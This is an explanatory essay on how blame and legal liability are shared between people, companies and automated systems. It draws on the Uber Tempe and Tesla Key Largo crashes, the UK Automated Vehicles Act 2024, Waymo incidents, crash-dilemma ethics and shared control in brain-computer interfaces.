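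The same data suggest that she could respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. On the approach to Herzberg, the only alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine, as contributing factors. The agency does not assign legal fault, and the law keeps its reports out of damages claims, but readers can easily take the word "cause" as a finding of fault.

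In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor announced finding no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, prosecutors charged Vasquez, an Uber employee, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, presents Vasquez as a clear example of a moral crumple zone. He argues that her streaming illustrates the vigilance decrement, because a person watching a reliable system will look for stimulation. He also argues that blaming her excused the faults in the design.

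The timing makes this only partly convincing. Vasquez's phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so fading attention during that drive doesn't explain why she turned to the show. Boredom may still explain the habit, since she had supervised the same 11-mile loop 73 times. The NTSB calls her behaviour both a deliberate distraction and a typical effect of complacency, and the two descriptions are compatible.

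Uber had good reason to expect such behaviour. In the 11 months before the crash, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the footage unless someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone ever reviewed Vasquez's. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have objected to the television show, but about five months before the crash Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

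### The Key Largo crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office with Autopilot, a level 2 system, turned on. According to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion for Summary Judgement in Wrongful Death Suit* (2025), the cruise control was set at 45 mph, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck a couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

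McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. Companies usually settle such cases or get them dismissed, but in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sent this one to a jury. She rejected the claims that Tesla had built this particular car badly or had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, but allowed the claims that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. According to her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the plaintiffs' expert criticised where Autopilot could operate, how it monitored drivers, when it warned or braked, and how Tesla informed its customers.

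Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In its manual and on-screen messages, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Bloom considered the manual's warnings clear, but she let the jury decide whether drivers could realistically find them on the car's touchscreen. As Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters, she also ruled that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

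That expectation matters to the knowledge condition for blame. If Tesla led McGee to believe that the car would stop, he understood the risk less well. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that even the name Autopilot was misleading (Fortune, 2025). The NTSB had already warned that such names add to public confusion about what cars can do. But a reasonable driver would hardly conclude from a name that he could stop looking at the road while holding down the accelerator.

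### How the jury reached $243 million

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share of that sum, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. In millions of dollars, the total is

$$0.33 \times 129 + 200 = 42.57 + 200 = 242.57.$$

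This matches the exact award of $242,570,000 reported in *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article by the website CarComplaints. More than four-fifths of the award is therefore punitive damages. The jurors held McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, but a reader who sees only the total could easily think they mainly blamed Tesla.

Tesla could have paid much less. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

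Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that on November 9 the company was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness. The appeal appears to be still pending as of December 2026.

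The appeal could also change the size of the award. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to void the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026). If the court based that limit on Tesla's $42.57 million share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

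Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could stifle innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such verdicts give companies a reason to make safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. A carmaker that fears a huge award could install better driver monitoring, or it could withdraw a feature that prevents more crashes than it causes, and one verdict isn't enough evidence to tell which is more likely.

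### Where the moral crumple zone fits

Both drivers were distracted by their phones, and both companies had reason to expect inattention, but the drivers had different jobs and knew different things.

| | Vasquez in Tempe | McGee in Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Paid operator with at least three weeks of training | Car owner on his way home |
| Instructions | Watch the road, keep hands near the wheel, no phone | Keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over |
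| Chance to prevent the crash | About two to four seconds to react, if attentive | Could have looked up, slowed down or stopped at the sign |
| What the company knew | It had caught 18 operators using phones | Investigators had linked an earlier Autopilot crash to inattention |
| Consequences for the person | Criminal conviction | Separate settlement, 67 percent of the fault |
| Consequences for the company | Settlement, no charges | $243 million verdict, under appeal |

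McGee had too much control over the car to be a moral crumple zone, and he made the crash worse by pressing the accelerator. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 80 percent of the acceleration of gravity, it needs about 180 feet to stop from 45 mph and about 300 feet from 62 mph. Accelerating therefore added about 120 feet to the distance McGee would have needed to stop even if he had been watching the road. The jury was right to assign him a substantial share of the blame.

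Vasquez had less control than McGee, because Uber had removed many of the safeguards that might have saved Herzberg if Vasquez failed. But preventing that crash was her job, and she probably could have done it by watching the road. Her training also makes it harder to argue that she misunderstood the task. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits her case mainly because prosecutors charged only her.

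The term "moral crumple zone" would fit Vasquez much better if she had been following instructions. Uber expected its lone operators to record unusual events on the tablet, which meant briefly looking away from the road. Suppose Vasquez had glanced down for two seconds to report a stopped school bus just as the car came out of the curve. She could have missed her chance to brake while doing what Uber asked. If prosecutors had charged her anyway, she would have been a moral crumple zone in the full sense.

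Tesla's lawyers say that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* (2026). The strength of this defence depends on how predictable the recklessness was and how easily Tesla could have reduced it. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Williston, Florida, killing its driver. The NTSB listed inattention and overreliance on the automation among the causes. In 2017, about a year and a half before McGee's crash, it urged Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways of detecting when drivers stop paying attention.

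A company with thousands of drivers can be nearly certain that some of them will look at their phones, although it cannot tell which ones. The company therefore has a duty to plan for inattention, but this does not excuse a driver who stops watching, because each driver can still choose to watch the road. After the crash, Uber showed that such planning was possible by putting a second person back in each car and installing a camera system. When the operator behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, the system sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. In the three minutes before she hit Herzberg, Vasquez looked down seven times for at least three seconds each.

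Htin proposes that courts treat a company as negligent if it has someone supervise a system without designing the job around the limits of human attention. Companies like Uber could then no longer point to the person in the seat as their safety measure. Courts could still blame that person under this proposal, but some laws go further and free the occupant from blame while an approved system is driving.

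Jurors in a civil case divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100 percent because there is one loss to pay for. Moral blame doesn't have to be divided this way. Vasquez can be blamed in full for choosing to stream a show, and so can Uber for leaving her alone in the car, even though she pleaded guilty.

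## Driverless cars and the law that makes companies answerable

When a car drives itself and nobody has to watch the road, no supervisor can be blamed for looking away. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead makes a company legally responsible for how the car drives. The Act covers England, Scotland and Wales, though most of it is not yet in operation.

### The roles in the Act

A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". Neither Uber's test car in Tempe nor McGee's Tesla would qualify, because each needed a person watching the road.

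The transport secretary authorises a car to drive itself in particular places and conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather. Each authorisation must name an "authorised self-driving entity", which could be the carmaker or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for making sure the car keeps driving safely and legally. It must have a good reputation and sound finances, and anyone can look up its name in a public register.

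Some of these cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she could take control but is not driving. She doesn't have to watch the road, and she commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. In other respects the law still treats her as the driver, so she must be sober.

The car can issue a "transition demand" for her to take over. The government must set rules to ensure, as far as is practicable, that she can notice the demand even if she has a disability, and that she has enough time to prepare and take control. Meanwhile, the car must keep driving safely. It must alert her again when the time runs out, and deal safely with the situation if she still does nothing. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds she gets, so regulators will have to decide how long a person needs to stop what she is doing and understand the road situation.

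A robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat. Its journeys will need a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way.

### One crash under the Act

Suppose an authorised car is taking Maya, its user-in-charge, along a residential street at the 30 mph limit while she reads. Children are playing on the pavement beside a row of parked cars. Seven-year-old Sam runs out from between two of the cars. Maya's car brakes hard but hits him at 23 mph and fractures his skull.

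Prosecutors could not charge Maya with careless driving, because her immunity covers offences that arise from how the car drives. Her position depends on how she behaved.

| What Maya did | Her position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Read a magazine | Immune from prosecution for how the car drove |
| Drank too much before the journey | Immune for how the car drove, but open to a drink-driving charge |
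| Ignored a transition demand until the time ran out | Not immune, unless the car then failed to respond safely as the rules required |
| Took over just before the crash | Immune if the car created the danger and she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver |
| Switched on self-driving when a sensor was obviously broken | Open to a charge of using an automated car in a dangerous state |
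| Tampered with the car so that it drove itself outside its approved area | Not immune |

Maya must prove that the car was driving itself and that she had not let a transition demand expire. She would probably need the car's data to do this, and the company holding it might prefer to find that she was in control. The government can require companies to collect and share this data, so her protection depends partly on how well it writes those rules.

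The company would not face a careless driving charge either. Instead, the transport secretary would ask whether the car had committed a "traffic infraction", meaning something that would be an offence if a person had been driving. Careless driving would count as one, and a careful driver might well have slowed down for the children. If the car committed an infraction, the transport secretary could order the company to prevent similar infractions, make it compensate people who suffered as a result, fine it, or restrict or suspend the car's authorisation.

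The company would risk criminal charges if it had misled the government about safety. Say its engineers knew that the car reacted late to children emerging from behind parked vehicles, and the company left this out of information it had to provide. The basic offence of withholding safety information carries up to five years in prison, and the maximum rises to 14 years if the hidden risk leads to a death or serious injury. The basic offence also covers senior managers who agreed to it and any manager the company nominated as responsible for the information. The nominated manager has a defence if he took all reasonable precautions. If the company had disclosed the weakness and the government had approved the car anyway, it would not have committed this offence.

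Sam's compensation comes from an insurer, because the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself. His family would have to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless. A court could reduce the payment if Sam was partly at fault, though courts expect little caution from a seven-year-old. The insurer could not use its policy terms to cap what it owes him, the way Doctronic tried to with its patients in Utah.

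The insurer could then try to recover the money from anyone else legally liable to Sam, such as the company if its software was defective. If the insurer could not prove that anyone else was liable, it would bear the cost and pass it on through premiums. The company could therefore be responsible for the car's driving under the 2024 Act without paying anything for Sam's injury.

His parents would also want to know why the car was going at 30 mph. Government inspectors could investigate and demand the company's data, but their job is to reduce future risks, and they may not give an opinion on who was to blame. They must report any findings to the transport secretary. The Act lets the government make rules about publishing those reports but doesn't give the family a right to an explanation. Quick compensation could make an explanation less likely, because if the insurer pays without a dispute,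 there is no trial where the family can question the engineers.

### What was in force in December 2026

Maya's situation could not arise yet, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft closed in September 2026. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported in October that officials still had to analyse the responses and that another consultation was due around the turn of the year. The government expects the full system by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), which summarises a minister's letter to MPs.

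Part of the Act is already in effect, and since May 2026 it has allowed the government to grant permits for automated taxi and bus services. But Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxis in September without using these permits. Popa (2026) explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars have ordinary minicab licences, which legally require a human driver.

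That driver is in much the same position as Vasquez was in Tempe, and an injured pedestrian may be worse off than Sam. The 2018 law covers a car only when nobody needs to monitor it. The law firm Anthony Gold therefore doubts, in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), that the law applies to a robotaxi with a safety driver. The law also applies only to cars on an official list, and the list was empty in June, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). The pedestrian would probably have to show that somebody was at fault or that the car was defective.

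Local officials have limited influence over driverless services. The government grants permits for taxi-like services in London, but it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends giving Transport for London the power to license these services itself. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wants a cap on the number of robotaxis, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. Questions such as how much extra traffic a street should bear are also value choices, and a national safety test does not settle them.

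Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) explains that from January 7, 2027, companies will commit an offence if they use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to promote a car that the government has not authorised as automated. "Autopilot", which the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case called misleading, is not on the list of restricted words. But a broader section of the Act covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about what a car can do.

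### Waymo's remote staff and the closed motorways

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software can't interpret something, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question and camera images to a remote worker. She can answer the question or suggest a route, but she doesn't steer the car. Waymo says that the software remains in control and can reject her suggestion. She can't brake for a child who runs into the road, because she responds to requests and does not watch each car continuously.

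Her role could still matter in a crash. Suppose a car stops at a motorway slip road and its software prompts her to say whether the road is open. The camera shows her part of a sign, she says yes, and the car drives towards a road crew. The service is AI-led, but this decision depends on her answer to a question the software framed. She could easily become a moral crumple zone if investigators looked only at her answer. Under the British Act, they would also have reason to examine the licensed operator, which is responsible for how people respond to such problems.

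Waymo's cars have driven into closed roads. In June 2026, after several incidents in California and Arizona, the company recalled 3,900 cars because a software fault could lead them into motorway construction zones. On November 5, three more cars drove into a construction zone. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's motorways. Waymo suspended motorway rides throughout the United States but kept operating on city streets.

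Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had broken a rule that any licensed driver should know. They had driven past stopped school buses, which American drivers must not do while children are getting on or off.

The British Act would allow a response close to California's. The transport secretary could bar a car from driving itself on motorways and leave the rest of its authorisation in force. This kind of sanction has an advantage over punishing a driver, because it affects every car that runs the same software. If a court bans a human driver for ignoring a closure sign, the ban does not stop the next driver from making the same mistake.

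### How careful a driverless car must be

Under the Act, the safety principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads that are safer than they would be without such cars. The Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles is *Automated vehicles* (2026), in which the department proposes to require only equivalence to careful and competent drivers. It points out that this is already stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

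Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired. Officials reply that nobody has defined a higher standard, that the proposed one matches draft international rules, and that asking for more would delay the safety benefits. The argument about delay is reasonable but depends on numbers that nobody has. If the proposed standard saved 100 lives a year, and a stricter one saved 150 but took two years longer to introduce, the stricter one would catch up in total lives saved after six years. A government could also start with the lower standard and raise it later, although companies might then resist a change that made their existing cars illegal.

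Officials decided against a numerical target, mainly because Britain will not have enough data for some time. As with the 250 renewals in Utah, a small sample can easily miss rare harms. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion miles of traffic, and an equally dangerous self-driving fleet would have a 5 percent chance of covering 600 million miles without a death. A hundred taxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years to cover that distance.

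Injuries are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The department cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research, which covers 56.7 million miles in the United States and reports 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. That result is impressive, but it compares Waymo's cars with average drivers, not careful ones. The London committee was also unconvinced that such results would carry over to London's complex roads.

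An overall improvement could also leave some people worse off. If driverless cars cut road deaths in a city from 100 to 70 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 15, cyclists would have good reason to object. Under the draft principles, driverless cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Officials will still have to decide how large an increase is disproportionate.

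### The choices made before Sam ran out

The important judgement was how fast the car should drive past parked cars when children were nearby. The company's engineers made it months or years before the car hit Sam, and no one made an ethical judgement in the second before the collision.

The effect of that choice can be calculated in the same way as the stopping distances in Tempe and Key Largo. This calculation assumes that the car takes half a second to react, that braking slows it by 7 metres per second each second, and that a child appears 12 metres ahead. At 20 mph, the car stops in about 10 metres and does not hit the child. At 30 mph, it needs about 20 metres to stop and hits the child at 23 mph. Driving down a 400-metre street at 20 mph instead of 30 takes 15 seconds longer.

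Engineers who set the lower speed would be deciding that protecting the occasional child is worth adding 15 seconds to millions of journeys. Most people would probably agree when children are playing on the pavement, but fewer would want the car to slow down for every parked vehicle at midnight. Engineers make similar trade-offs when they set the following distance, the space a car leaves for a cyclist and how likely a hazard must be before the car brakes. Uber made this kind of choice with its one-second delay in Tempe.

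In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street outside a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison is about how well the car braked, but the investigation also covers whether it should have been going 17 mph in the first place.

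A human driver also makes these choices, often without noticing, but only for one car. A company makes them for a whole fleet and can test the consequences in advance, so it has less excuse for making them without thinking. It can also write down its reasons, but the department left explainability out of the draft principles and said other parts of the system should deal with it. If those parts do not require companies to explain settings such as speed near children, Sam's parents could learn exactly what the car did but not why anyone considered it acceptable.

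### German rules and the Moral Machine

Public debate has often focused on the more dramatic case of a car that cannot avoid a crash and must "choose" whom to hit. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving, several of which concern unavoidable accidents. Under these rules, cars must put human life before animals and property, and must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The commission rejected offsetting one victim against another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also said that people who create the risk by using the car must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

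The commission concluded that nobody can standardise the hardest decisions, those between one human life and another, in advance in a way that is beyond ethical question. In 2021 Germany wrote some of the commission's rules into law, including the priority for human life and the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. The British draft is less specific. It says a car should minimise the potential for harm, but gives no guidance for cases where reducing the harm to one person increases it for another.

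The Moral Machine was an online survey that asked people to make such choices. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and decided who should die, for instance two elderly passengers or three children on a crossing. *The Moral Machine experiment*, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, analysed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

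That preference conflicts with the German ban on distinguishing by age, so a company that gave its customers what they wanted might build a car that German law forbids. The survey does not show that the ban is wrong, because a popular preference can still be unjust, and the participants were volunteers who were disproportionately young and male.

### Whether crash dilemmas mislead

Critics object that the survey describes situations cars will hardly ever face. A car whose brakes have failed seldom has exactly two options with certain results. Its sensors give probabilities, and in the last second it may not be able to steer accurately enough to act on a decision about whom to hit. If a car recognises a dilemma early enough to choose, it can usually slow down instead. The critics therefore think engineers who spend their time ranking victims are neglecting speed, since a slower car could have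 avoided the dilemma. *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, makes a similar argument and urges people to consider everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view.

Sam's case supports the critics. At 20 mph there would have been no collision and therefore no dilemma. The survey also leaves out the decision that mattered most, because it begins after the brakes have failed.

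Defenders, including Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who helped to create the Moral Machine, reply that the dilemma exists across a fleet even if no single car ever faces it. For example, a car passing a cyclist with a lorry in the next lane could move half a metre towards the lorry, making the cyclist safer and the passengers slightly less safe. If, over a billion such manoeuvres, the move reduced cyclist deaths from 30 to 20 and raised passenger deaths from 5 to 9, ten fewer cyclists and four more passengers would die. The setting would have this effect even though an engineer could describe it as a matter of lane position and no car would ever face a choice between victims.

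This reply seems right, and it makes the dilemmas useful for deciding how to distribute risk, though not for programming what a car does in the last second before a crash. The German rule against sacrificing people who are not involved would favour the cyclists here, even if the numbers were closer. Market pressure might favour the passengers. In a 2016 study, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that always protected their passengers. Because cyclists have no part in the sale of the car, this preference is a good reason for a regulator to set, or at least review, the balance of risk between them and the passengers.

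### Whether company liability settles the blame

There are good reasons to place moral responsibility where the Act places legal responsibility. The company chose how the car drives, profits from it, knows most about its weaknesses and can correct them in every car. It meets the control and knowledge conditions far better than Maya does. Naming the company in advance also prevents the carmaker, the software developer and the operator from blaming one another after a crash.

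But legal responsibility under the Act is mainly a duty to keep cars safe, and a company can have that duty without deserving blame. Suppose a car was driving at 15 mph, braked instantly and still hit a boy who had jumped from a wall. The insurer would probably pay if the car was a cause of the accident, and the company would have to examine what happened. But blaming the company would be unfair if no reasonably designed car could have avoided him. A payment to Sam doesn't settle whether the company deserves blame, since the insurer owes the money whether or not anyone at the company was careless.

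Other people may share the blame. If the company had told the transport secretary that its cars would drive past playing children at 30 mph, and he had approved them, he would have accepted that risk on the public's behalf. His approval would not excuse the company, because it still chose the speed. Within the company, the manager who overruled an engineer's request for a lower limit is more to blame than the engineer, but a fine on the company does not distinguish between them.

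Maya could deserve blame that the law doesn't recognise. Suppose she had looked up from her magazine three seconds before the crash, seen Sam step towards the gap between the cars and realised that her car was not slowing. She could have braked but decided to leave it to the software. She would still be immune because she was the user-in-charge and the car had not asked her to take over. There are good reasons for that rule. If the law punished her for failing to intervene, she would have to keep watching the road, a supervisor's job that people do badly. She might also make some situations worse by grabbing the wheel. But if she understood the danger and could easily have stopped the car, Sam's parents would be right to blame her, even though no court could convict her for how it drove.

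## Brain–computer interfaces and shared control

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and translates it into commands for a device such as a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. The signals are noisy, so engineers add AI software that estimates what the user wants and helps to do it. The person and the software then steer the same movement at the same time, unlike in Maya's case, where the car did all the driving and the braking was clearly not hers. Shared control produces a fused decision, and each side's contribution is harder to identify than in a pooled diagnosis because the person and the software react to each other many times a second.

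### An AI copilot for a brain signal

In a 2025 study in Nature Machine Intelligence, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested an AI "copilot" for brain–computer interfaces. Four people wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp. One program decoded the movements they intended, while another inferred their goal from camera images and helped them reach it (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025).

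The four participants had to hold a cursor on each of eight targets for at least half a second, and to move four blocks across a table with a robotic arm. All of them were significantly faster with the AI copilot. One, a man paralysed from the waist down, moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it.

The participant's cursor control was almost four times better with the AI, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*. The publisher's release, in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, seems to apply the fourfold gain to the robotic arm as well. This is puzzling because he never completed the arm task without the AI, so there is no unassisted time to compare.

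Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, called it a preliminary proof of concept, with one patient, no control group and tasks unlike those of daily life. The patient had also lost the use of his legs but not his arms, so the study provides little evidence about the people who most need a robotic arm. Fernández thought the AI helped "without taking control away from the user". In shared control generally, whether the user keeps control depends on how engineers combine the user's commands with the AI's.

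### How the two commands mix

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) separates two parts of the design. Arbitration is the division of authority between the person and the machine, and policy blending is the method of combining their commands. The simplest blend is a weighted average,

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}},$$

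where $u$ is the velocity of the robotic hand and $\alpha$ is the AI's share of control. At $\alpha = 0$ the user steers alone, and at $\alpha = 1$ the AI does.

Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, used this blend with two people who had paralysis in all four limbs and electrodes implanted in their brains. Each object had an invisible cone around it, 25 cm long. Outside the cone the user had full control. Inside it, the software assumed that she wanted the object and took a larger share as the hand approached. Their paper uses $\alpha$ for the user's share. In terms of the AI's share, their rule is

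$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,11.6D-6.9}},$$

where $D$ falls from 1 at the far end of the cone to 0 at the point of grasping.

| Distance from the grasp | AI's share | User's share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 1% | 99% |
| 20 cm | 8% | 92% |
| 15 cm | 49% | 51% |
| 10 cm | 91% | 9% |
| 5 cm | 99% | 1% |
| 0 cm | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The users had complete control of the arm for 51 percent of the average successful trial, but almost no control over the hand's position in the last few centimetres. They still had to command the hand to close, and they regained control of its movement once it held the object.

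In a test of moving blocks onto a platform, the first participant succeeded in 78 percent of trials with the AI's help and 22 percent without it. The second succeeded in 46 percent with it and never without it. Both found the task much easier with the AI. The researchers chose the constants 11.6 and 6.9 by hand, so they decided how early the user would give up control in exchange for a steadier grasp.

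### Reaching for the wrong cup

The software can help only after it has guessed the goal, and it can guess wrong. Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, describe how an earlier version of the system chose between objects. It assumed that people move towards what they want by a fairly direct route. For each object, it worked out how much of a detour the hand's position implied:

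$$\text{detour} = (\text{start to hand}) + (\text{hand to object}) - (\text{start to object}).$$

If the objects are equally likely at the outset, the probability of each is proportional to $e^{-\text{detour}}$.

Suppose Ruth, who is paralysed, wants a glass of water. The glass and a mug of hot tea are both 30 cm ahead of the robotic hand, with the glass 10 cm to the left and the mug 10 cm to the right. She tries to steer left, but noise in the signal moves the hand 15 cm ahead and 3 cm to the right. Compared with a straight path from the start, going through this point adds 3.5 cm to the route to the water and 0.2 cm to the route to the tea. With distances in centimetres, the software calculates a 96 percent probability that she wants the tea. If the designers had measured in units of 10 cm, the probability would be 58 percent. The scale is an assumption about how straight people's movements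 are, and it could easily be too strict for someone with a noisy signal.

In experiments by Muelling and colleagues, the AI helped the user reach the object it judged most likely to be the target, and its share of control depended on the hand's progress towards that object. The AI could therefore have as much control when it put the probability of its guess at 58 percent as when it put it at 96 percent.

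About 12 cm from the mug, the AI has three-quarters of the control by Downey and colleagues' rule. Ruth has noticed the mistake and steers left at 6 cm per second, while the AI steers right at 4. Counting right as positive, the hand's sideways velocity is

$$u = 0.25 \times (-6) + 0.75 \times 4 = +1.5 \text{ cm per second}.$$

The hand keeps drifting towards the tea while Ruth tries to pull it away. She would have to steer left at 12 cm per second just to stop the drift, and at about 38 cm per second once the hand was 10 cm from the mug.

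Engineers can design shared control so that the user can break away from the AI's guidance. Muelling and colleagues increased the user's share of control when her command differed greatly from the AI's. Downey and colleagues filmed a participant moving the arm away from a block that the software had wrongly chosen.

Mistakes were rare in the tests. When the second participant had to pick one of two blocks, he lifted the right one in 22 of 24 trials with the AI and 11 of 24 without it. He lifted the wrong block once, while using the AI. In the earlier test by Muelling and colleagues, wrong guesses spoiled one of 36 trials. Shared control may therefore prevent many failed grasps but occasionally cause the user to grasp the wrong object, though two errors are too few to establish a rate. Most users would probably accept that trade-off with toy blocks but might hesitate with a glass of water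 and a mug of hot tea.

### Commands that the user gives only once

*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that reads a brief brain signal once to choose a target, then lets an AI policy carry out the whole movement using cameras, instead of mixing commands from the brain and the AI. The team tested it in simulation with recordings of monkeys' brain activity. In the first test, the robot lifted the intended cube in 27 of 30 scenes.

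The researchers tested whether the brain signal determined the choice by replacing it with one recorded for a different direction. In 16 scenes, another cube lay in that direction. The robot went for that cube in 13 of them, lifted nothing in the other three, and never lifted the original target.

This design would make it easier to establish who did what, because the user chooses the object and the software chooses every movement. But Ruth could not correct a misread signal, since the system would not read her brain signals again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an error in decoding the intent carries through the whole attempt. They had no live user who could have objected.

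### Mann's crash dilemma in real time

In an article for IMD, Hamilton Mann uses the autonomous car as his example of fusion. He suggests that when a crash is unavoidable, a brain–computer interface could link the driver's brain to the AI so that the two resolve the dilemma in real time.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres a second and reaches an obstacle 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. If it brakes as hard as the car on Sam's street, it needs about 13.8 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 6.2 metres, or 0.45 seconds. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, ten drivers in a simulator took 0.76 seconds on average to respond to an emergency. With that reaction time, Mann's driver would hit the obstacle at about 28 km/h. A car that waited for her judgement before braking would therefore cause a crash it could have avoided.

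Braking alone cannot prevent the crash if the obstacle appears within about 14 metres, but then the driver has even less time. At 10 metres she has 0.7 seconds, or just under a second if the car brakes while she thinks. The simulator drivers also had an easy task, since they only had to brake when the car in front did. Mann's driver would have to see who was in each possible path, understand the risks and decide whom to endanger. If the car normally drives itself, she may be reading a magazine and have to look up first.

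A faster link to the brain would save some time. In 2011 Stefan Haufe and colleagues asked 18 people in a simulator to follow another car at 100 km/h and brake when it did. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), by members of the same group, reports that the system could detect emergency braking about 130 milliseconds earlier than the pedals alone, which would shorten the stopping distance at that speed by 3.66 metres. A later study with 20 people in a real car, on a closed track, found similar brain signals. *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* points out that the system also measured activity in the leg muscles, so not all of the time saved came from the brain signals. For Mann's driver, 130 milliseconds would cut the speed of impact from 28 km/h to about 22, which could spare someone a serious injury.

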